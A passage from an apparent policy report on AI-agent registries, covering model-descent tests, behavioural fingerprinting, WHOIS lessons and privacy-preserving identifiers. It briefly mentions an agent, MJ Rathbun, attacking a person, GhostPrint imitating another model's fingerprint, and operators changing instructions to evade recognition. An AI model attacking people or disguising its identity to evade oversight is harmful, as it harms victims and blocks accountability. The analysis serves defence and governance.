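| Kuditipudi and colleagues | A's training order and the suspect's word probabilities, or estimates of them | More than 40 | Strong evidence in all but six cases | – |
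| Nasery and colleagues | Secret prompts and the suspect's answers | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | Marks persist | – |

The rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and set different limits on false matches. The rates also mostly cover cases where the developer wasn't trying to hide anything. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin may be able to weaken or remove the evidence.

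### What the registry could keep

The most useful record would be a copy of each model's weights, because testers could use it for comparisons that haven't been invented yet. The registry should archive even public models, in case their developers delete them. An independent organisation could hold a private model's weights in escrow, releasing them only under agreed conditions. That organisation would be an attractive target for thieves, and many developers would probably refuse to take part.

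A small sample of the weights would be a reasonable compromise. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes, and the organisation could compute it during registration without keeping the model. The sample would be less useful if a better test later needed other parts of the weights.

If the registry also kept test questions, an independent tester would have to keep them secret so that B couldn't train its model to answer those 40 questions differently. Planted marks need the same protection, and the tester should note which ones it has already used. A should deposit its marks before it publishes the model. Otherwise, A could find unusual replies in B's model and claim to have planted them.

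An independent tester could also help settle disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain measurements of the two models' weights, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs of models. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis went offline. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

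The registry should require whoever registers B to name its parent models, and use the tests mainly to check that declaration. B's entry could show whether its parent was "declared", "tested" or "disputed". Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only basis for enforcement, so the registrant should be able to explain a mismatch before the registry changes B's record. Since the tests can't reliably identify a teacher, the registrant should also declare any model whose answers were used to train B.

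A match would be most useful for a recall. If A found that its model misread certain account numbers, the registry could warn B even if B had forgotten to name A's model, and B could warn C.

Tracing a fine-tuned model to its original would prove very little about who runs an agent. If A's weights are public, anyone could have downloaded them, and A may never have heard of B, C or E. Even a mark unique to B's licensed copy would show only that the model came from that copy, which someone might have bought or stolen from B. To stop the agent that sent the 40,000 euros, the bank would still need to know that C was running it.

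## Can an agent be recognised by its behaviour?

A bank that receives a payment order from an agent with no identifier, or with a stolen one, can still look at how the agent behaves. A recognisable pattern of behaviour is a behavioural fingerprint. What goes into it depends on who is watching:

| Observer | What the observer can see |
|---|---|
| Someone who can talk to the agent | Answers to chosen questions, and writing style |
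| A website | Clicks, scrolling, typing, mouse movements and the pauses between them |
| The owner of a tool that the agent uses | The order, timing and content of tool calls |
| A network operator | The size, direction and timing of encrypted packets |
| E's bank | Payment orders, their timing and some traits of the connection |

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) separates active fingerprinting, where the observer chooses the questions, from passive fingerprinting, where the observer can only read replies to other people's questions. The bank's position is "blind" fingerprinting, where the observer sees only the effects of what the model does. The bank can also examine how the agent opens its encrypted connection, which can reveal the software library that opened it, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). But many products use the same libraries.

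It is fairly easy to tell an agent from a person, harder to name its product or base model, and much harder to pick out one operator's agent.

### Agent or person?

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven agent products each completed 1,000 runs, and 56 students contributed another 546. The students' mouse pointers moved continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Manus also typed unusually fast, with about a millisecond between keystrokes, and Skyvern filled in all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then typed the rest.

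A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, used such habits to tell the students and the seven products apart with an F1 score above 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of matches that are correct. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven, Manus, which Cloudflare lists in its directory of verified bots.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. Mouse and keyboard behaviour alone separated the agents and the people without error. Connection traits alone gave 77% accuracy and never correctly identified Google's Gemini agent, whose connections looked almost the same as those of Claude and ChatGPT. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so the connection traits used to recognise people may partly be traits of that laptop.

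These agents weren't trying to pass as people. A developer could add wandering mouse movements and typing pauses, but imitating a person convincingly would take more work. The bank has no mouse movements to examine, because C's agent sends payment orders through an interface built for software. E is also allowed to use an agent, so the bank learns little from knowing that software sent the order.

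### Which model or product?

An early method, described in *LLMmap* (2024) by Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, sends an application a set of prompts and uses a classifier to identify the underlying model version from the replies. As *Invisible Traces* (2025) explains, a good prompt gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different settings. LLMmap identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy.

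Recognising an agent by its answers works only if the agent answers questions from strangers. C's bookkeeping agent reads invoices, so the bank would have to hide its questions in an invoice, which is also how a fraudster would attack the agent.

Other methods identify an agent by how it carries out a task. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses. All the models used the same harness, the code that passes a model's commands to the browser. The average F1 score for identifying the model was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for one model, Seed 2.0 Lite, on one set of tasks. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored as low as 45%.

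Pauses were the best clue, because models differ in how long they take to act and how much that time varies. But the classifier's average F1 was only 0.27 after ten recorded events, compared with 0.72 after 100, and a sub-agent that sends one payment may produce far fewer than 100.

Encrypted traffic can also help identify an agent. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, each with its own instructions or tools. Their program, AgentPrint, divided each conversation into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes in each. It identified the custom version with an F1 score of 0.866 without reading the text.

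*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) distinguished ten small open-weight models by their encrypted traffic with 97.7% accuracy. The classifier could even tell apart two models with the same 14-billion-weight Qwen base, one of which had further training in scientific reasoning. The fingerprint therefore describes the whole running service, including how fast the server sends each piece of text. It wouldn't let an investigator trace a model back to the one it was derived from, which requires tests of descent.

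Identification also becomes less accurate as the list of candidates grows. Lugoloobi and colleagues' scores fell from about 0.97 with two models to between 0.74 and 0.78 with 14. Pouryousef and colleagues' accuracy fell from 98.5% with five models to 92% with 20. A registry could contain thousands of products, far more than the number of models in these tests.

### Agents that the classifier has never seen

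A classifier trained only on registered agents will identify an unregistered agent as one of them. If MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, was unregistered, such a classifier would have identified it as whichever registered agent behaved most like it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect a model that was missing from its training data. They left out one model at a time and measured the chance that the classifier would rate a random run by that model as less familiar than a random run by a model it was trained on. Guessing would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed 2.0 Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks.

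AgentPrint performed better. Its median F1 stayed above 0.80 when Zhang, Deng and colleagues added conversations with 166 other custom versions of ChatGPT. But these versions all ran on one company's platform, and an investigator may not know whose platform an agent runs on.

### After a change of instructions or tools

A fingerprint learned under one set of conditions often fails under another:

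| What changed | Study | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | Lugoloobi and colleagues (six models) | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.21, about the same as guessing |
| The agent's instructions | Lugoloobi and colleagues (four models) | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| The wording of the prompts | Pouryousef and colleagues (ten models) | 93% | 70% |
| The task, on the same website | Lugoloobi and colleagues (14 models) | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
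| The task | Wang and colleagues (seven products and people) | Above 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.80 |

Wang and colleagues' scores stayed above 0.93 on new tasks when the team combined behaviour with browser traits such as fonts and screen size. Those traits don't depend on the task, but an operator can change them by moving the agent to another machine.

An agent's behaviour remains distinctive after its instructions change, but it no longer matches the old fingerprint. When Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained their classifier on agents with the new instructions, it scored 0.96. The registry would need fresh examples after every change, and an operator who wanted to avoid recognition could keep changing the instructions.

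Fingerprints may also change without any action by the operator. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists gradual changes in the model, randomness in its replies and new rules about what it refuses among the things that disturb fingerprints. Wang and colleagues noticed that the browser traits of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent changed during their study, probably because OpenAI had updated the agent.

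### Whose agent is it?

C's 1,000 customers all use the same product, with the same model and tools. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would classify two agents with identical software and decision-making as the same system. Before testing AgentPrint, Zhang, Deng and colleagues removed custom versions of ChatGPT that did the same job through the same underlying service. A registry couldn't remove E's agent just because it resembled another wholesaler's.

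Individual people are much easier to distinguish. Kang and colleagues cite a study that combined browsing habits with browser traits and achieved an F1 of 0.869 across 100,000 users. But people develop their own habits, whereas C's agents get most of theirs from C.

Some differences between customers would remain. E has its own suppliers, payment dates and standing instructions, which may affect what its agent does. Kang and colleagues also found that the encryption methods an agent's browser preferred probably reflected the type of machine it was running on. But these are traits of E's business or D's computers, and E could change most of them in an afternoon.

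### One agent among a million

Suppose an investigator has a recording of an agent's behaviour and compares it with 1,000,000 records, one of which is the right one. The matcher finds the right record 99% of the time and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

- Right record flagged: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- Innocent records flagged: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flagged records that are right: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

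The investigator gets a list of about 1,001 agents, each with roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being the right one. Describing a match with any of them as "99% accurate" in court would be very misleading.

Other evidence can shorten the list. Suppose logs show that only 2% of the agents were active at the time, 10% of those were on D's machines, and 5% of those had access to an account at the bank. If these facts are unrelated to one another and to the fingerprint, and the right agent fits them all, the list shrinks quickly:

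| Evidence so far | Innocent records left, on average | Share of remaining records that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Plus time | 20 | 5% |
| Plus host | 2 | 33% |
| Plus account | 0.1 | 91% |

The fingerprint contributes a lot here. Time, host and account alone would leave about 100 innocent records.

But the facts are often related. C's agents behave alike, run at the end of the month and use D's machines, so if E's agent is the right one, the matcher may also flag the other 999, and the time and host would rule out very few of them. In the wrong-payment case, the account number already identifies E, so the fingerprint adds almost nothing. A fingerprint would be more useful against an agent like MJ Rathbun, which had no bank account to trace, but the investigator would also have less evidence to shorten the list.

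An error rate of 0.1% is optimistic as well. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested 13 methods of detecting malicious agent activity from encrypted traffic. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so labelling every run harmless would also have been 90% accurate. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the 20 malicious runs.

Several of those methods raised no false alarms in the 189 harmless runs, but that sample, like Bin Adil and Aamir's 107 unrelated pairs, is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. A matcher with that rate would flag about 16,000 innocent agents in a registry of a million. A matcher would have to be tested on about 3,000 innocent agents without a false alarm to show that its rate is below 0.1%.

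### What belongs in the record

A behavioural fingerprint shouldn't be used as an identifier, because it changes when the agent changes and C's 1,000 customers may all have the same one. Investigators can use it as a lead alongside other evidence. Its best use is probably to check whether an agent still behaves like the version in its record.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes between identifying a model from a list and checking a service's claim about which model it runs. As with tests of descent, checking one claim is safer than searching the whole registry. An auditor could give C's agent the same 50 test invoices each month, with no real money involved, and compare its tool calls, pauses and decisions with the previous results. Reusing the invoices would prevent a change of task from being mistaken for a change of model. Even with a false alarm rate of 5%, C would have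 to explain a false alarm only about once every 20 months.

Like a changed hash, a mismatch would only be a reason to ask C for an explanation. A match wouldn't prove that nothing had changed. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* points out that similar behaviour doesn't show that two models have the same weights, and cites GhostPrint, a method a provider can use to tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

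The registry should require a new fingerprint with every product version, because new instructions or tools can make the old one useless. It should also require one at regular intervals, since a company that hosts a model may replace it without telling anyone. Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents, so any interval is partly a guess, but monthly seems reasonable for an agent that makes payments. Lugoloobi and colleagues could retrain their classifier on 14 models in about three seconds, but collecting the behaviour took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models they accessed online.

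A false match could do serious harm. If the bank froze every account on the investigator's list, about 1,000 innocent businesses might be unable to pay their suppliers. An innocent operator might also struggle to clear its name, because it would need logs of what its agent was doing at the time. And a fraudster could imitate another company's agent. A registry should therefore never suspend an agent because of its behavioural fingerprint alone, and a bank should have other evidence, such as a signature or a matching log entry, before it freezes an account.

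The fingerprints could also help attackers. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that if a website recognises a visiting agent's model, it can choose an attack known to work on that model. The registry should therefore publish the date and result of the latest check but not the fingerprint, which the auditor should keep.

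## Who should be able to read the record, and would it stay accurate?

A registry of agents could make every field public. The domain-name system did roughly that for decades, and its records were often wrong. Since 2018 it has hidden most personal details, which has made it harder for investigators to find the people behind a website.

A customer who wants a web address ending in .com, called the registrant, buys one from a registrar, such as GoDaddy. A separate organisation, the registry, keeps the master list of .com names. ICANN, a non-profit that coordinates domain names, sets rules by contract for generic endings such as .com and .org, but not for national ones such as .nl.

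Until 2018, the public lookup service WHOIS gave anyone the name and contact details of a domain's owner, and police, intelligence agencies and brand owners all used it (Moynihan, 2024, *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2*). Its replacement, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), became the definitive source for generic domains on 28 January 2025. RDAP can give different people different answers (ICANN, 2025), so a police officer could see fields that other people can't.

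### How accurate were the public records?

In 2009 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, checked 1,419 records for ICANN. They came from the five largest generic endings, which had about 101 million domains between them. NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) applied three tests:

1. The postal address had to be one where mail could arrive.
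2. An independent source, such as a phone listing, had to connect the name with the address.
3. The registrant had to confirm by phone that they owned the domain and that every detail was correct.

| Result | Estimated share of domains |
|---|---|
| Passed all three tests | 23% |
| Owner confirmed the domain, but with a minor error or no independent link between name and address | 24% |
| Good address and a plausible name, but no interview | 25% |
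| Bad address, or no link between name and address, and no interview | 21% |
| Failed everything | 8% |

Not all of the other 77% were false. Interviewers spoke to 529 registrants, and none denied owning the domain. Many others didn't answer a call from a survey company, and an unlisted phone number could be enough to fail the second test. The bottom two rows are more worrying, because NORC thought that registrants with questionable intentions were most likely to be there.

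ICANN later ran larger, mostly automated checks. *WHOIS ARS Project Information* (ICANN, 2023) describes tests of format, such as whether an email address contained an "@", and of whether the contact details worked, such as whether an email bounced. *WHOIS ARS Phase 2, Cycle 6 Report* (ICANN, 2018) covered 12,000 records. In 98% of them, at least one phone number or email address worked. Greimann (2018), in *New WHOIS ARS Report (Phase 2 Cycle 6) Now Available*, called this clear evidence of improvement, although only 60% of the phone numbers worked.

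The trade news site Domain Incite reported that in an earlier round, from 2016, at least one contact worked in 97% of records, but every contact worked in only 65%. Software checked that the postal addresses existed, but nobody sent a letter to test them. The survey also didn't check that the contacts belonged to the registrant, so a fraudster who entered a stranger's address and phone number would have passed.

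The share of "accurate" records therefore depends mostly on the test:

| Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Name and address not missing or obviously false (GAO, 2005) | About 95% |
| No evident errors in .us records (2025) | 94.6% |
| At least one working phone number or email address (ICANN, 2018) | 98% |
| Every contact works (ICANN, 2016) | 65% |
| Owner found and all details confirmed (NORC, 2009) | 23% |

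The .us figure comes from Registry Services' *usTLD WHOIS Accuracy Annual Report 2025* (2026), for which reviewers examined 5,000 records. An agent registry could report a similar figure even if the bank's call reached someone who had never heard of C. It would be more useful to test whether the person who answers can stop the agent.

### Why so many records were wrong

Registrants didn't have to prove who they were or where they lived. Domains were also so cheap that many owners paid little attention to them. Several people NORC reached weren't sure at first whether they had registered the domain, and one had given the address of the person whose computer she was using. More than 20% had never heard of WHOIS. The error registrants reported most often was an old address they hadn't updated after moving, much like the lapsed company details in the LEI system.

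Other people gave partial details on purpose. A phone book lets people stay unlisted, but WHOIS didn't.

NORC suggested comparing the registrant's name and address with those on the payment card, which would catch careless errors but not a thief with a stolen card. Stricter checks cost more, and registrants would end up paying, so a registrar that introduced them alone would probably lose customers to cheaper competitors. *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*, from the Dutch registry SIDN, adds that low prices matter most to registrants with dubious motives.

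Agents would make this problem worse, because a script can register thousands of them. If a proper identity check cost 20 euros, C could afford one a year for itself, but checking all 72,000 running copies every year would cost 1.44 million euros annually. That is another reason to leave the copies' identifiers to C and check only the operator, the product and the models.

### After the records went dark

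The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Registrars weren't sure how to apply it, and personal data disappeared from WHOIS almost everywhere, including for people outside Europe.

ICANN's current *Registration Data Policy* (2026) still requires registrars to collect the registrant's name, address, phone number and email address. Where the law requires redaction, registrars hide the name, street, postcode and phone number. They must still publish the registrant's country, the domain's status and dates, and an email address and phone number for reporting abuse to the registrar. They replace the registrant's email address with a forwarding address or a web form.

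A registrar may also redact data when the law doesn't require redaction, if the registrar has a "commercially reasonable purpose". It doesn't have to consider whether the registrant is a person or a company, so it could hide C's details even though the GDPR protects people, not companies.

Some domain owners use a proxy service, which registers the domain in its own name and lets them use it. NORC found that domains registered through privacy and proxy services had the most accurate records, because the services had no reason to hide their own names and addresses. But an investigator who looked up such a domain would learn only which service the owner used. An agent registry could have the same problem if it accepted a hosting company as the "operator" of every agent the company hosts.

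Investigators can ask for the hidden data. In November 2023 ICANN launched a pilot service that forwards requests to registrars. People submitted more than 3,700 requests in the first two years (ICANN, 2026). Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. The rest were partly approved or concerned data that was already public.

Registrars didn't have to take part. Ten left in June 2025, according to Murphy (2025), and by the end of the pilot the participants managed only 46% of domains. If an investigator picked a domain at random and the 26% approval rate held, the chance of getting all the requested data through the service would be about 12% (0.46 × 0.26). The figure is only a rough guide, because real investigations don't involve random domains and investigators can also write to a registrar directly.

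Some denied requests may have lacked a good reason, but requesters also complained that registrars were inconsistent. CircleID's *Meeting Report* (2024) describes some registrars that seemed to deny trademark requests automatically. Investigators who asked a registrar not to alert the suspect sometimes got an automatic reply telling them to use the registrar's own procedure instead. The service also couldn't confirm that someone who claimed to be a police officer was one. ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) recommended adding such a check, starting with law enforcement.

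Demand for access is hard to judge. Requests to Tucows' *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)*, one registrar's own system, fell from just over 2,000 in 2018 to just under 500 in 2025. Investigators may need the data less than they expected, or they may have given up asking.

In March 2026 ICANN's board declined to adopt the existing plan for a permanent system. According to Sinha (2026), in *GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report*, the board wants every registrar to take part. It also wants a way to request data about customers of registrar-owned proxy services, deadlines for urgent requests, and a way to authenticate police. The pilot service will continue until November 2027 while a new team revises the plan.

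The bank's case, a missing 40,000 euros, wouldn't count as urgent. ICANN limits urgent requests to imminent threats to life or critical infrastructure, or of serious injury or child exploitation, and only authenticated authorities will be able to make them.

### The EU's duty to verify

The EU tried to reverse part of the redaction with NIS2, a cybersecurity directive adopted in 2022. Article 28, in the official text on EUR-Lex, tells member states to make registries and registrars:

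- keep accurate and complete records of each domain, its registration date, and the registrant's name, email address and phone number;
- have procedures for verifying the data, and publish those procedures;
- publish any registration data that isn't personal;
- answer every access request within 72 hours, and disclose data when the request is lawful and well supported.

The record may still not stay accurate. Article 28 also doesn't specify who checks the data or how. Denmark's registry already required Danish registrants to confirm their identity with the national electronic ID, whereas SIDN, the Dutch registry, checked data only after registration and only if it had a reason to. If the rules depend on where the registrar is based, customers can switch to a registrar in whichever country asks for least. SIDN would avoid this by applying the registry's national rules to every domain in the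 registry, wherever the registrar is based.

EU countries had until October 2024 to pass national laws implementing NIS2, but four still had none in May 2026, according to Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026). In Germany, the registrar IONOS began publishing organisations' contact details again on 6 March 2026. webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026) reports that individuals' details stay hidden, but that IONOS warned sole traders it would treat them as organisations if they had filled in the "Company" field. An agent registry should ask operators directly whether they are private individuals, so that it doesn't publish someone's home address because they filled in a company field.

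It is too early to tell whether Article 28 has made the data more accurate. A registry of agents could reasonably take 72 hours to disclose a name, but that is much too long to wait for someone to stop a payment agent.

### Should investigators be able to link records?

Security researchers often learn more from the links between records than from any single record. If a criminal registers 20 domains with the same phone number, finding one can lead to the other 19. DomainTools' *What's RDAP and Whereis Whois?* (2025) describes this method and says registration data remains valuable even with redactions. DomainTools sells domain data to investigators, so it has an interest in access. Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, also wants the EU's NIS2 directive to restore access to registration data to help fight cybercrime.

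Moynihan writes that research shows a clear link between crime and hidden registration data. That doesn't prove that publishing the data would reduce crime, because criminals have more reason to hide their details and could enter false ones if they had to publish them. She also writes that European registries, which had restricted public data earlier, had lower rates of abuse than registries elsewhere. CENTR, which represents those registries, argues that the domain system doesn't need registration data to work or be secure, and that the cost of verification will make European domains less competitive.

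Links between public records can also compromise privacy. A phone number that connects a criminal's 20 domains can equally connect a woman's business website to an anonymous blog she writes about her health. Fraudsters can also copy public details to register a similar domain in the real owner's name.

An agent's activity could reveal even more. Flanagan compares knowing that somebody visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's requests may reveal the person's aim, their limits and which decisions they are willing to delegate, and no single company in the transaction needs all of that.

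Flanagan worries that the information that services exchange to trust an agent could also let them link one person's activities across the web. A website can recognise software as an agent without knowing whose it is. But if the same identifier appears at an airline, a clinic and a recruitment site, a data broker could combine the three visits, and one of those sites probably has the person's name.

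This is a warning about what could happen, though websites and data brokers already track people's browsing in this way.

A registry can reduce the conflict by treating operators and principals differently. The public could see every product that C runs, because C is a company selling services to others, but it shouldn't be able to see everything an agent has done for E, and especially not for a private person.

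### A target for thieves

A complete registry would also be worth stealing. If it held the payment limits and approved suppliers for all 1,000 of C's customers, a thief could find the agents allowed to make the largest payments and learn which suppliers to impersonate. Chan and colleagues warn that a data breach could expose IDs to the public, that a government could obtain them through a legal investigation, and that anyone who legitimately receives a user's identity could pass it on.

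The best protection is to avoid collecting the data centrally. E and its bank can keep the payment limits, C can keep its customer list, and the registry can record only who holds each of them. But an investigator would then have to ask several companies, one of which may have closed. ICANN deals with a similar risk by making registrars deposit copies of their registration data with an approved escrow agent. C could likewise deposit an encrypted copy of its customer records, which the escrow agent could release if C shut down or a court ordered it.

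### Three levels of access

The remaining fields can be public, open only to a service the agent is dealing with, or open only to an authority such as the police or a court. Chan and colleagues, for example, would consider showing a user's verified identity only to government authorities.

A field's access level should depend on how urgently somebody needs it as well as how sensitive it is. The incident contact has to be public because anyone harmed by an agent needs it at once. The name of E's finance director can wait for a formal request, because knowing it wouldn't stop the next payment.

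The domain system's experience suggests some rules for authority-only fields. One body should decide on all requests, because separate registrars reach different decisions. It should verify who is asking, give written reasons when it refuses, and record every disclosure. Police should be able to ask the registry to keep a disclosure secret for a limited time, after which the registry would tell the person whose data it disclosed.

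### A different identifier for each service

Access levels alone don't prevent tracking, because two services could compare the identifiers they legitimately receive. C could prevent this by giving each service a different code for the same agent:

code = hash(C's secret key, agent's identifier, name of the service)

The bank would get the same code every time, so it could build up a history of E's agent. A supplier's website would get a different code. Without C's secret key, the bank and the supplier couldn't use the codes to tell that they were dealing with the same agent.

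One of the main arguments for a common identifier is that several sites could complain about the same faulty agent. They still could under this arrangement, because C can recompute the codes. If the bank and the supplier each sent a complaint with their own code, C would see that both were about one agent. An authority could require C to do the same for an investigation. If C were dishonest, the authority would need the secret key from escrow.

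The two services can still link the visits of E's agent if it gives both of them E's name or delivery address. If E ran the agent under its own domain, a domain-based agent name would also identify E to every website. C's domain reveals little about any one customer because it covers 1,000 of them.

### Proving one fact

Sometimes a service needs a fact about the principal but not its identity. A wholesale website may sell only to registered businesses, for example. E's agent could prove that E is one without revealing E's name:

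1. The company register lists several facts about E, including its name, its address and "registered business: yes". It adds a long random number to each fact and hashes each pair.
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives the agent the list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. The agent sends the website the signed list, the fact "registered business: yes" and the random number that goes with it.
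4. The website hashes the fact with its random number, finds the result in the list and checks the register's signature.

The random numbers keep the other hashes from revealing anything useful. Without them, the website could hash the name of every known company until one matched. The list should also include the agent's public key, and the agent should sign its request with the matching secret key. Otherwise, anyone who copied the proof could use it.

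Two websites that received the same list could still compare copies and see that they had the same visitor, so the register would have to issue a new list with a new key for each website. More advanced cryptography can avoid this but is harder to build.

The same method could protect E's limits. If the list included "may pay at least 5,000 euros: yes", a supplier could accept an order for 4,000 euros without learning that the limit was 10,000. Chan and colleagues mention a similar problem with an agent's standing instructions, which may contain private information. A service might need to know only whether the instructions include a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safety rules.

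### The bookkeeping agent's fields

For C's agent, the fields could be divided like this:

| Field | Who can read it | Who checks it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, version and status | Everyone | The registry, by asking C to confirm them every month | Six years after the version ends |
| C's legal name and company number | Everyone | The registry, against the company register, every year | Six years after C stops running the agent |
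| Incident contact | Everyone | The registry, with a test message every month | Until C replaces it, plus 18 months |
| B's model and A's base model | Everyone | An independent tester | Six years after the last product using them ends |
| Public keys, with dates | Everyone | The registry, with a test signature | Six years after the key ends |
| Copy's identifier and its parent | The service it contacts | C issues them; the bank looks for duplicates | 18 months |
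| E's payment limits and their end date | E's bank | The bank, before every payment | 18 months after they expire |
| D as the host | The service it contacts | D, by attestation | 18 months after C leaves D |
| E's name, as the principal | Authorities, and services that E deals with by name | C, from its contract with E | 18 months after the contract ends |
| Name of the finance director who gave authority | Authorities and E's bank | E | 18 months after the authority ends |
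| Beneficial owner of C | Authorities | The registry, from ownership documents | Six years after the owner changes |
| Who holds the logs | Authorities | An auditor, who requests a sample every year | As long as the logs exist |

"Keep" sometimes means that someone other than the registry stores the field. C would store the copies' identifiers, for example, and E's bank would store the limits.

The periods are judgements. E might not notice a small wrong payment until its accountant closes the year's books, so 18 months gives it time to find the error and complain. Six years allows for lawsuits, although the right figure depends on national time limits for suing. Keeping data longer also gives thieves more time to steal it. Croatia, according to Moynihan, makes registries and registrars keep data for 25 years after somebody's right to a domain ends.

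For the monthly test of the incident contact, the registry could send a code and ask a person at C to return it within an hour, along with the name of a test copy they have just stopped. An email that doesn't bounce should not be enough to pass. If nobody replied, the registry could mark the contact as "not working", and the bank could refuse payments from C's agents until C fixed the contact.

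## How could registration reach agents built on open weights?

A bank's threat to refuse payments may keep C's incident contact working, but it doesn't reach people who never registered. Anyone can download A's open-weight model, fine-tune it and run an agent on their own computer without telling A, and A can't register or switch off a copy it doesn't know about.

A company that hosts a closed model has much more control over it than a company that releases open weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Moonshot couldn't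 disable the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

Open models are also too capable for a registry to ignore. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

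Attackers already use open-weight models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs that security teams originally used to test defences. The resellers illegally sell access to hosted models, so the developer of a closed model may not know who is using it either.

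### Six places to ask for a record

An agent still depends on other people for its model, often for a computer or an address, and always for the services it acts on. Each of them could ask for part of the record:

| Point of contact | What it can see | What it could demand | How an operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the weights | Its own model, and perhaps the first people to download it | Nothing from later users, but it can register the model's name, version, hash and parent | Get the weights from somebody else |
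| Model-sharing site | Uploaders' accounts, files and downloads | The parent model and a contact for the uploader | Pass files on privately |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, payment details and machines | The operator's identity and an incident contact | Use a home computer or a less careful host |
| Domain registrar | The registrant and the domain | The operator's contact details | Run the agent without a domain |
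| Payment network | Payer, payee, sum and time | The principal, the limits and the operator | Pay through the owner's ordinary account |
| Service the agent contacts | The account and the requested action | The agent's identifier and proof of its authority | Act inside a customer's own session |

### Publishers and model-sharing sites

A publisher knows its model well but knows little about who later uses it. The publisher could therefore be required to register the model once, at release, so that B and every other developer can link to that entry.

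Current rules require less than that. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, but it exempts most models released under free and open-source licences, except those that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Licences can fill part of the gap. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. C's product would be far too small for such a term to apply.

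A duty to register could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A duty to file a short description would probably be easier to defend than a duty to get permission before publishing.

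Model-sharing sites could make the "base model" field compulsory and use descent tests to check suspicious entries. Hugging Face already lets publishers require a login and contact details before somebody downloads a model. But a list of downloaders is a poor record of who operates agents, because some people may download a model and never run it, or get a copy from a colleague. C might also download B's model once and use it for 1,000 customers.

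### Cloud hosts

The cloud host, D, can do more than anyone earlier in the chain because it knows who pays for the machine that ran sub-agent four and can stop that machine. The most capable open models also need a lot of hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would take up 550 gigabytes even at four bits each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Smaller models run on laptops, however, and are capable enough for an agent that sends spam.

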